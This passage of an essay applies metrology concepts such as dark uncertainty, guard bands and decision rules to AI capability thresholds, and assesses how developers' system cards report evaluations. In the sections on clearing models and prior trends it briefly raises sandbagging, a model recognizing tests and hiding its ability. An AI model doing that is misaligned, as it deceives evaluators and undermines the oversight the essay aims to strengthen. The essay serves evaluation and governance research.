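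Small exceedance probabilities are therefore the least trustworthy. In the worked example, the threshold with a 2% probability is 2.1 standard uncertainties above the estimate. If AI evaluators' errors were distributed like the differences in Bailey's data, that probability would be between 7% and 17%. This range is rough because Bailey compared measurements with each other instead of with the truth. Even so, an evaluator should hesitate to report a 1-in-1,000 chance calculated from a normal curve.

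Chemists call the missing part "dark uncertainty". Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, found that uncertainties calculated by the GUM's approach were generally well below the actual spread between laboratories. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) gives an example in which many laboratories measured the lead in the same tuna. Their stated uncertainties implied that the results would have a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual standard deviation was 0.122, about four times as large.

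The committee, which advises analytical chemists, also warns that an itemized budget can omit important errors. A chemist measuring pesticide in food might list the uncertainties in the weights, volumes and instrument readings, and get a total of about 2%. But the most important errors occur earlier, when some of the pesticide stays in the food or breaks down before it reaches the instrument. These losses are hard to quantify, so they tend to be left off the list. In an AI evaluation, the errors from elicitation are similarly important, hard to quantify and likely to be left out. The committee also cites a study in which laboratories that based their uncertainty on repeating their own measurement were by far the most likely to have errors much larger than their reported uncertainty. An AI developer who calculates an error bar from repeated runs is using the same method.

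Incentives also encourage understating uncertainty. Chemists learn to be proud of small uncertainties, and customers may choose the laboratory that promises the smallest. AI developers have a more direct interest in the result, because a distribution that is too narrow can make a model just below a threshold look safely below it.

### Including disagreement in the total

When several methods or laboratories have measured the same thing, metrologists can estimate dark uncertainty from the disagreement. A random-effects model treats each result as

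xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ

where μ is the true value, εᵢ the error that laboratory i has allowed for in its stated uncertainty, and λᵢ an additional error of unknown origin. The spread of the results, beyond what the stated uncertainties can explain, gives an estimate of how large the λᵢ typically are. Toman and Possolo (2009), in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons*, use such a model to keep every participant's data and include the disagreement in the total uncertainty.

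In *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), Dixson, Pintar and colleagues show that assuming different methods agree can understate the combined uncertainty. They reexamined measurements of lines about 13 nanometers wide, the scale of features on computer chips, made by two kinds of electron microscopy and one kind of X-ray scattering. A random-effects model, which allows for differences between methods, gave the combined width a 95% uncertainty of ±0.8 nanometers. A model that assumed the methods agreed gave an uncertainty up to five times smaller. They also note that dark uncertainty matters relatively more as individual methods improve, because their narrower intervals no longer cover the differences between methods.

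Suppose that three teams independently estimate an AI model's horizon at 8, 12 and 20 hours, each with a standard uncertainty of 10%. If the evaluator combines the estimates using only these stated uncertainties, the geometric mean is 12.4 hours with an uncertainty of 6%, and the probability of exceeding 16 hours is less than 1 in 100,000. If she also includes the disagreement between the teams, the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale is 0.27 and the probability rises to about 17%. With just three teams, the size of the disagreement is itself poorly known, and a distribution that allows for this gives 22%.

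The same idea applies to calibration curves. *Errors-in-variables calibration with dark uncertainty* (Cecelski, Toman and colleagues) fits a curve to calibration data that disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow. For time horizons, the corresponding data are the human working times. But a random-effects model can only detect differences between results. If all three teams use the same scaffold, and that scaffold elicits only half of the AI model's ability, they may agree on a horizon that is far too short.

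### Checking AI intervals

If an evaluator's 95% intervals are right, about 95% of them should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called the coverage, and checking it requires a better measurement for comparison, or at least an independent one.

Metrologists organize comparisons for this purpose. According to Frahm and Wright, in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, the main aim is to demonstrate that laboratories' stated uncertainties are correct. The most common test uses the normalized error:

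E = (x − x_ref) / √(U² + U_ref²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, x_ref the reference value, and U and U_ref their 95% uncertainties. A laboratory passes if E is between −1 and 1. For AI, several teams could test one frozen model, each with its own tasks, human times and scaffold, and compare their log horizons. Wide intervals make it easy to pass, so the test is useful only if the intervals are reasonably narrow. If one team reports 12 hours and another 27, each to within a factor of two, E is 0.83 and both pass. If each claimed to be within 20%, E would be 3.1 and both would fail. Some metrologists propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", for comparisons in which the reference is too uncertain to determine whether the laboratory passes.

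AI evaluators already have some evidence about the coverage of their intervals. METR's enlarged task set produced horizons that mostly fell within the old intervals, but Nguyen and Fithian's new curve put some weaker models' horizons outside them. Neither result is a clean test, since much of the data was the same.

A proper test would also need many cases. With 20 independent 95% intervals, the chance of four or more misses is less than 2% if the coverage is as stated. But if the true coverage is only 80%, there is still a 41% chance of fewer than four misses. One evaluator's intervals for 20 models are also not independent, because a mistake in the human times would shift all of them.

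The components estimated by judgment are harder to check and more important. AI evaluators have an advantage over the chemist, whose water sample changes with time. They can save a model's weights, record a range for how much they think better elicitation could add, and retest the model two years later with the best new methods. If the gain exceeds the top of the range, the range was too low. If it doesn't, they still can't be sure the range was high enough, because even the later methods may miss some of the model's ability.

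*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) offers little support for replacing this work with a fixed widening of every judged range, for example by the fourfold gap in the tuna comparison. Its discussion of research on overconfidence describes the problem as psychological, with no mathematical fix that works consistently, although changing how people are asked for their estimates may help a lot. Psychologists have tested one such change, which is to give people a range and ask how probable it is that the answer lies inside. For elicitation, an evaluator could ask experts for the probability that a determined team would at least triple a model's horizon, and record how often each expert was right.

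## Deciding whether a threshold is crossed

If a model has a 27% probability of exceeding a threshold, someone still has to choose how much probability is too much before the developer can decide whether to add safeguards. Metrologists treat that choice as a separate step. The JCGM covers it in JCGM 106, a 2012 guide to conformity assessment (checking whether an item meets a stated requirement).

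### Two limits and the gap between them

The JCGM distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value of the measurand, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The law's 5.2 milligrams of iron per liter is a tolerance limit, but the chemist compares her result with the acceptance limit. The gap between them is the guard band. A decision rule, which the laboratory writes down beforehand, describes how to account for uncertainty in the decision.

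The chemist can pass water that breaks the limit, which is a false acceptance, or fail water that meets it, which is a false rejection. Metrologists call the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people each error usually harms. For an AI model, "accepting" means treating it as below the capability threshold, so a false acceptance is a missed crossing and a false rejection leads to needless safeguards.

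Under the easiest rule, simple acceptance, the two limits are the same, so there is no guard band. The chemist's 5.0 milligrams per liter is below 5.2, so the water passes. The JCGM contrasts this with a standard for manufactured parts that set a default guard band of two standard uncertainties, so a part that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. With the chemist's standard uncertainty of 0.15, that rule puts the acceptance limit at 4.9, and the same water fails.

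Under simple acceptance, a true value exactly on the limit has an even chance of passing, because half of all readings will fall on each side. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes this problem in factories, where engineers approve a production process if its estimated quality index reaches a set value. For a process exactly at that value, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows. A larger sample narrows the range of true values for which the verdict is unreliable, but it doesn't help at the limit itself.

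Metrologists still widely use simple acceptance, provided the uncertainty is small. One rule for verifying measuring instruments limits the 95% uncertainty to a third of the largest permitted error. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from Britain's national accreditation body, calls a verdict "worthless" if nobody considered the uncertainty at any stage. A time horizon that could be half or double the estimate is far too uncertain for simple acceptance near the threshold.

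### Guard bands around 16 hours

The invented threshold of 16 hours shows how large the guard bands would be. Suppose first that the only uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, with a standard uncertainty of 0.354 in the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence on one side, the guard band is 1.645 standard uncertainties:

1.645 × 0.354 = 0.582, and e^0.582 = 1.79

On a logarithmic scale the guard band is a factor, here 1.79, so the evaluator divides and multiplies the 16-hour threshold by it. She can declare a model below the threshold with 95% confidence if the reading is under 16/1.79, or about 8.9 hours, and above it if the reading is over 16 × 1.79, or about 28.6 hours. A reading between these limits, such as 12 hours, supports neither claim.

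The next table compares this rule with simple acceptance, for models whose true horizon is known.

| True horizon | Reading above 16 hours | Declared below | Neither | Declared above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 3% | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 21% | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| 32 hours | 97% | 0% | 38% | 62% |

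The guard bands make false declarations rare, but most models within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold get no verdict, so a decision rule has to specify what happens to them. In an example from UKAS, where a pressure must not exceed 120 kilopascals, the item passes at readings up to 120, fails above 130 and is retested in between.

When a model is tested more than once, the evaluator should combine all the readings instead of using the last one. A model with a true horizon of exactly 16 hours has a 5% chance of a reading under 8.9 hours. If the developer can test it on up to five independent sets of tasks and stop at the first reading that low, the chance of this favorable result rises to 23%.

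With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 1.79 equals 0.84 doublings, or about three months of progress. A developer whose models follow the trend would reach 8.9 hours about three months before reaching 16, and 28.6 hours about three months after. Whether the developer acts at the lower limit or the upper one therefore changes the start of the safeguards by about six months.

These limits are still too close together, because they account only for the choice of tasks. The standard uncertainty was 0.56 once the curve, the noise in the human times and elicitation were included. That moves the limits to 6.4 and 40 hours, and each guard band then corresponds to nearly five months of progress. METR's set of 228 tasks ended at 30 hours, so no horizon within its tested range would have been long enough to show with 95% confidence that a model was above the threshold. A developer who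 promised to act only on such proof would not have had to act on any result in that range.

The JCGM also takes prior knowledge into account. A factory that rarely makes parts near the limit will make few wrong decisions even with a crude instrument. An AI developer is in a worse position because each new generation of models moves closer to the threshold. Suppose the trend in earlier models predicts a horizon of 20 hours for a new model, with the same standard uncertainty as the test (0.354), and the test gives 12 hours. Bayes' theorem weights the two equally and gives 15.5 hours, with a standard uncertainty of 0.25. The probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours is then 45%, compared with 21% from the test alone. The developer may have good reasons to doubt the trend, but a test result well below it could also mean that the evaluators failed to elicit the model's full capability or that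 the model was sandbagging.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Placing a guard band on the permitted side of the limit protects the public, and the JCGM calls this guarded acceptance. Placing it on the forbidden side, called guarded rejection, protects whoever is under suspicion. The same measurement can lead to opposite decisions under the two rules.

Speeding is the JCGM's main example of guarded rejection. A police radar measures speed with a standard uncertainty of 2%, and a court wants to be at least 99.9% sure that the driver broke a limit of 100 kilometers per hour. The police should therefore issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 or more. A second example is nandrolone, a steroid that some animals produce naturally but that farmers may not use to promote growth. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per liter. A laboratory that tested its method on ten samples found a standard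 deviation of 0.20, and it treats an animal as suspect only if the measurement is 2.37 or higher. The guard band is 1.83 standard deviations instead of 1.645 because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The World Anti-Doping Agency uses the same principle. Its threshold for salbutamol, an asthma drug, is 1,000 nanograms per milliliter of urine, but laboratories report a finding against an athlete only above a "decision limit" of 1,200, to allow for measurement uncertainty. Some athletes who exceed the threshold therefore go unreported, which the agency accepts to avoid punishing innocent ones.

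If AI developers followed this principle, they would treat a model as safe until its reading passed 28.6 hours. A model with a true horizon of 24 hours, 1.5 times the threshold, would then go without safeguards 69% of the time. That would be hard to defend for a threshold about mass harm. A false doping charge can permanently end an athlete's career, whereas a company can remove needless safeguards when better evidence arrives, although they cost it money and annoy its customers in the meantime. A missed crossing would mostly harm people who had no part in the decision.

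This argument favors guarded acceptance for AI, but doesn't show how wide the guard band should be. A 95% rule is only a convention. The width should depend on how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm.

### What the costs imply

Let p be the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, C the cost of needless safeguards and M the cost of a missed crossing. If the developer adds safeguards, they are needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. If it does not, the expected loss is pM. Adding them is the better choice when

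pM > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

If M is 20 times C, the developer should act once p passes 1/21, or about 5%. Jiang and Yang derive the same rule for factories, where C is the cost of rejecting a good process and M is the cost of approving a bad one. In their simulations, the rule mainly changed decisions near the threshold, and it could substantially reduce losses when approving a bad process was the costlier mistake.

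The rule can be translated into hours. The table uses the standard uncertainty of 0.354 again.

| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to needless safeguards | Act when p exceeds | Act when the reading exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% | 28.6 hours |
| Equal | 50% | 16.0 hours |
| 4 times | 20% | 11.9 hours |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 8.9 hours |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 7.0 hours |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 5.4 hours |

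Every guard band therefore implies how bad needless safeguards are relative to a missed crossing, whether or not anyone has thought about it. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) similarly describes industrial rules as implicit approximations to cost-based decisions. Comparing a point estimate with the threshold treats the two errors as equally bad, while waiting for 95% confidence that a model is dangerous treats needless safeguards as 19 times worse than a missed crossing.

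The cost rule can also settle a decision when the probability is in dispute. In the worked budget, changing one assumption at a time moved the probability between 8% and 53%. If M is 20 times C, the developer should add safeguards at either end of that range, so the argument about noise in the human times doesn't affect the decision. But an evaluator who left out elicitation would have reported 2%, and the developer would not have added safeguards. For this decision, the evaluators should focus on making sure that no large component is missing.

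The formula simplifies by assuming that safeguards prevent all of the harm. If safeguards cost C whether or not the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model without them causes harm of 21C, the net cost of a missed crossing is 20C, as before. The developer should then act once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 4.8%. If the safeguards stop only half of the harm, that probability rises to 9.5%, because the same spending prevents less harm. The formula also assumes that every missed crossing costs the same, although a model far above the threshold would probably do more damage than one just above it.

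Nobody has good figures for C or M, though some of C is visible. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Claude Fable 5's safeguards interrupted roughly 5% of a user's ordinary requests. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it delayed parts of the model's development and warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. M is much harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should be derived from expected harm, using a model of how the harm would occur. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks on this basis, but for biology it lacks a key input, experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

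M also depends on what other models can already do. Google DeepMind's policy counts an external release as adding little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This reasoning is correct for a single company, but if every developer follows it, each can cite the others' models and none will act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers measure this added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Two companies could therefore get different values of M for equally capable models.

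Choosing a decision rule is not a scientific decision. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call evaluating uncertainty a technical activity and selecting a rule a business decision. In their setting, a manufacturer weighs its losses from selling bad parts against its losses from scrapping good ones. An AI developer bears most of C, but the public would bear most of M. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore act too late, which is a reason for somebody else to set the ratio, or at least approve it. Outsiders will not all agree on the ratio either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, about thresholds for triggering an audit, that some stakeholders will be more willing to tolerate burdensome audits and others more willing to let a dangerous company go unaudited.

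### The evidence needed to clear a model

A low action level is demanding, because an evaluator has to push the probability below it before a model can go without safeguards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test can contribute. In red teaming, evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs. Suppose that a dangerous model would produce one in response to a fraction p₁ of the prompts and an acceptable model to half as many. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the model is dangerous shrink by the factor

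[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₁/2)]ⁿ

Going from even odds to a probability of 1/21 means reducing the odds by a factor of 20. If p₁ is 1%, this takes about 600 prompts, which is feasible. It takes 6,000 if p₁ is 0.1%, and 600,000 if p₁ is one in 100,000. A larger benchmark is therefore a poor way to clear a model when the harm is rare.

Evaluators can do better with tests that separate the two cases more sharply. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a skilled campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold, and two independent failures cut them 81-fold, which is more than enough. But a campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. This method again requires reference models of known ability, because evaluators need to know how often their experts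 succeed against models already known to be dangerous. Sandbagging limits the method further. If a model recognizes the tests and hides its ability in all of them, the failures share a cause and are not independent.

The probabilities at the bottom of the cost table are also doubtful because Bailey's data are a reason to distrust such small figures when they come from a normal curve. A developer who considers M to be 1,000 times C must show that p is below 0.1%. An evaluator who cannot defend a figure that low should conclude that the developer needs the safeguards, unless the model is so weak that no plausible error would matter.

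### How developers decide now

AI developers do not publish action levels, but some of their decisions resemble guarded acceptance. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could not clearly rule this out.

OpenAI did much the same with Astra. On August 7, 2026, based on a few days of internal results and experts' assessments, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It restricted the model's network access, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. In effect, the company used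 a sensitive first test to trigger precautions and a stricter second one to confirm the result. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is a useless criterion, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every horizon and so every model meets it. The policy needs to state how high the probability of being above the threshold must be. In the example, the criterion applies from a reading of 8.9 hours if it means a probability above 5%, and from 5.4 hours if it means a probability above 0.1%. If no probability is stated, a company under commercial pressure can start to treat higher probabilities as ruled out without changing the wording of its policy.

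The second finding about Astra rests on different evidence. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of them in training, so it built a test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts directing the assessment, it also built a working attack that broke out of a hardened browser, and another that gained full control of a hardened operating system.

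As Kaur points out, a demonstrated success can be stronger evidence than any number of failures, because it shows that the model can do the task. If the test wrongly shows a success for an incapable model only 1% of the time, one success can multiply the odds that the model is capable by up to 100. The remaining uncertainty is about the wording of the threshold. One route to the Critical level requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI does not explain how it generalized from the systems it tested to "many". AISI's later result on a simulated company network is relevant to the other route, which concerns novel attacks on hardened targets.

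Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 is closer to simple acceptance. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. It released the general version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. At a cost ratio of 20, that decision is reasonable if "some uncertainty" means a 2% chance that the model is above the higher threshold, but a 20% chance would justify the stronger safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, so a guard band would make little difference to that verdict.

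Google DeepMind has the most explicit margins. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), its decisions include a "safety margin" for several sources of uncertainty, including the limits of its tests and of its models of how attacks would happen. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level, its name for a capability threshold, it adds safeguards. It did this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, when it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, it concluded that the model was below that level.

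Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes them as a way to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A guard band of this kind has to cover progress between tests as well as measurement uncertainty. If assessments are three months apart and horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 1.78 between assessments, so the alert threshold in the example should be 8.9/1.78, or 5.0 hours. With a doubling time of 7 months, 6.6 hours would be low enough. The framework allows the company to adjust its alert thresholds when faster progress makes the buffer too small.

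Google DeepMind may also adjust its alert thresholds after a model has set off an alert, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the threshold was badly placed, but metrologists fix a decision rule in advance so that nobody can move the acceptance limit after seeing the reading. Google DeepMind could correct a badly placed threshold and still follow this practice by applying the new threshold only to later models.

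When successive models all reach an alert threshold, each new alert gives little new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Each time, the company concluded that the model was below the critical level and continued its safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer one. By the Bayesian method for small tests, 0 out of 13 is compatible with a success rate of up to 23%. A reader would need to know what success rate corresponds to the critical level to judge whether 23% is far enough below it.

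In the April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for less severe risks, which trigger proportionate measures earlier. The cost rule supports this design because measures with a small C, such as extra monitoring, are worth taking at a low probability. If a missed crossing costs 100 times as much as the monitoring and 4 times as much as delaying a release, the developer should start monitoring at a 1% probability of a crossing and delay the release at 20%, and can use the same distribution for both decisions.

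The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment, such as weak elicitation, and safeguards that fail. It must be appropriate to the risk, but the Code doesn't set a number. A signatory could therefore meet the requirement with a guard band based on a 5% action level or with a paragraph saying that it had been cautious.

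### Why a probability can still give a bright line

Some people will object that a safety threshold has to be a bright line, because "stop at 16 hours" leaves less room for argument than "stop if the probability is too high". A company that has spent a great deal on a model will find reasons to report a probability of 4% instead of 6%, and outsiders can't easily prove it wrong.

The guard band partly answers this objection because it also produces a bright line. In the example, safeguards start at a reading of 8.9 hours, and the engineers who apply the rule don't have to calculate probabilities. Police enforce speed limits the same way. Somebody decides once how sure the court must be and how accurate the radar is, and an officer then only checks whether the display shows 107. A regulator could likewise settle the cost ratio and the uncertainty before a model exists, and publish the resulting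 limit for a named test.

A wrong choice close to a line based on costs adds little to the expected loss, so it matters little that any such line treats nearly identical models differently. At a cost ratio of 20, a reading of 9.1 hours gives a probability of about 5.5%. The expected loss is then 1.1C without safeguards and 0.95C with them, so the wrong choice adds only 0.15C. Far from the line, where a wrong choice would add much more, the rule gives a clear answer.

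The uncertainty estimate is harder to protect from pressure. Halving it from 0.354 to 0.177 would raise the acceptance limit from 8.9 hours to 12.0, which gives developers a reason to understate their uncertainty as well as to measure better. Anti-doping officials avoid a similar problem by basing the decision limit on a single maximum uncertainty for all laboratories, so no laboratory can change the limit through its own estimate. For AI, the danger is an uncertainty that is too small, so a regulator could set a minimum instead. For example, developers would have to use at least 0.35 unless an outside comparison of several teams' results had shown that they could do better.

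A published rule also lets others use the verdict in later calculations. *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation* (Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues, 2021) shows that a bare statement of "conforming" is not enough for this, because it does not give the uncertainty. If the laboratory also states both limits and the minimum probability of conformity, readers can work the uncertainty out. In the AI example, a reader who knows that the threshold is 16 hours, the acceptance limit 8.9 hours and the confidence 95% can calculate the standard uncertainty as ln(16/8.9)/1.645, or about 0.36.

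If a fixed test score marks the threshold, developers can train their models or choose their scaffolds with that score in mind, and the test may stop being a fair sign of danger. No guard band removes this weakness. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on binary capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Such an assessment can include evidence that a single test score doesn't capture, including how well the safeguards work. But if the company hasn't stated an acceptance limit, outsiders cannot tell which result would have changed its decision.

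## What a capability report would state, and who would vouch for it

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires many entries on a calibration certificate. For example, a laboratory that declares an item within its limits must state which decision rule it applied. System cards serve a similar purpose for AI models, but developers largely decide what to put in them.

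### What goes on a certificate

NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Calibration Certificate Preparation* (2019) includes a sample certificate for an invented set of 21 laboratory weights. The one-kilogram weight has a mass of 1,000.00082 grams, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.92 milligrams. An expanded uncertainty is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor, here 2, which gives an interval with about 95% coverage. The certificate also lists the weighing procedure, the air temperature, the chain that connects the laboratory's standards to the international units, and the condition of the weights on arrival, which included fingerprints and dents.

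The weight's accuracy class allows an error of 20 milligrams. The laboratory reports that the weight belongs to this class because the uncertainty is less than a third of the permitted error and the measured mass, plus or minus the uncertainty, stays within the limits.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires nearly all of this. The laboratory must also note any departure from the published method, mark opinions as opinions, state that the results apply only to the items it tested, and identify any correction to a certificate it has already issued. UKAS's *Reporting calibration results* (2025) gives British laboratories a standard sentence for reporting uncertainty, which includes the coverage factor, the assumed normal distribution and the approximate coverage.

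Calibration certificates normally don't include a recalibration date, and a laboratory may recommend one only if the customer agrees or the law requires it. For reference materials, by contrast, ISO's *Reference materials — Contents of certificates, labels and accompanying documentation* (2023) requires a period of validity, as well as the intended use and, where applicable, a statement on commutability. In practice, NIST gives an expiration date only for materials that might become unfit for use (Choquette, 2025, *NIST Policy with respect to SRM/RMs currently in use without a statement*). It certified one such material, SRM 927f, until June 30, 2026, provided it was stored as NIST instructed and not contaminated.

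Methods for eliciting an AI model's abilities improve even when its weights stay the same. An estimate of the best that anyone can do with the model therefore needs an expiration date, although a test result obtained with the tools of 2026 remains a correct record of that test.

ISO also has a category for measurands defined by the procedure used to measure them, such as the crude fiber in a food. A different procedure would yield a different amount, so the certificate has to name the procedure, and users can compare only results obtained with it. Most benchmark scores are of this kind. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a case from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organization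 behind the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figures could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

### Checking system cards against the list

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers two of the company's capability thresholds. For biological weapons, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from an exercise in which participants worked with the model on a 16-hour task. Graders rated none of the participants' reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. For AI research, the card includes a summary by METR (2026). The table compares both with the entries on a certificate.

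| Certificate entry | Biology findings that Mowshowitz quotes | METR's summary on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Item tested | Present | Present: a named snapshot of the model |
| Measurand | Partial: feasibility of the reports, standing in for the threshold | Partial: ability to "fully automate" AI research |
| Method | Partial: task length, participants and graders | Partial: one named benchmark, a questionnaire and an interview |
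| Value | Present: at most 3 out of 10 | In words: "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 |
| Uncertainty and coverage | Missing | In words: "uncertain", "unlikely" |
| Traceability | Partial: comparison with Opus 5.5 | Partial: comparison with Fable 5.1 |
| Decision rule | Missing | Left to Anthropic |
| Date and validity | Missing | Partial: dated September 23, with a pointer to a later assessment |

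Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Of the 16 people who worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The Bayesian method for small tests gives a 95% interval of 57% to 93% for that share. The interval should probably be wider, because people worked in teams and may have influenced each other. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both findings are opinions about what would have happened without the model, so a calibration laboratory would have to label them as opinions.

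The missing decision rule is a bigger problem. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below the higher biological threshold, but asks what number would have changed the verdict. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring if Anthropic would have acted at 8, but much less so if it would have acted at 4.

For AI research, a reader could take METR's "unlikely" to mean 3% or 30%. METR was judging whether the model could fully automate the work, but a model can also meet Anthropic's threshold by doubling the pace of progress. METR separately estimated the speedup inside Anthropic at a factor of about 1.9, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If that range is a 95% interval and the distribution is lognormal, the probability that the speedup exceeds 2 is about 40%. If the card had given a probability and a decision rule, readers who disagreed with Anthropic's verdict could have seen whether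 they disputed the evidence, the definition or the acceptable risk.

The tested item also needs a precise description. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a result for one configuration may not hold for the other. METR tested a snapshot that its later report calls "Model 3 Early". The name suggests that training continued after the test. If so, a certificate would have to state why the result still applied to the released model.

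Other verdicts from 2026 have similar gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "some uncertainty" without quantifying it, and OpenAI does not explain its step to "many" hardened systems for Astra. At least one card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, meets the laboratory standard for amendments because it has a dated list of corrections. Two days after release, for example, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

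### What the guidance asks for

The closest counterpart to the laboratory standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks that was developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the number of questions and runs, measures of uncertainty, and the results that would rule a capability in or out. Unlike a calibration certificate, the criteria also cover how much time the developer had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about them. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test.

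NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks in general, from choosing a test to analyzing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the January 2026 text as an initial public draft, open for comment until March 31. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December.

In July, a guide by ten governments' AI institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), still linked to the draft. It tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record any change they make to a test along the way, the reason for it and its effect on the score. But the guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results, uplift studies or most questions specific to AI agents, so it leaves out much of the evidence that capability thresholds depend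 on.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, comes closer to those thresholds. It describes three common approaches. A developer can compare a new model with one it has already judged safe, test for a specific skill that attackers lack, or simulate a large part of an attack. The report calls for analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty, but it describes the practices of the Forum's members and does not cover outside assessment.

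Anthropic used the comparative approach in July in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, arguing partly from the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This resembles calibration against a reference item, but a chain of comparisons between models ends at an earlier judgment by the same company rather than at the standard with a known value and uncertainty that traceability requires.

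*Evaluation Cards*, a proposal from June 2026, asks evaluators to state which sources of uncertainty they considered, such as sampling, elicitation and grading, and which they excluded and why. This is close to an uncertainty budget. Even without numbers for the excluded sources, readers could see from such a list when an error bar covers only the choice of questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from the Canadian government, also asks for the context of use that a result should inform, much like the intended use stated on a reference-material certificate.

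### How often developers give intervals

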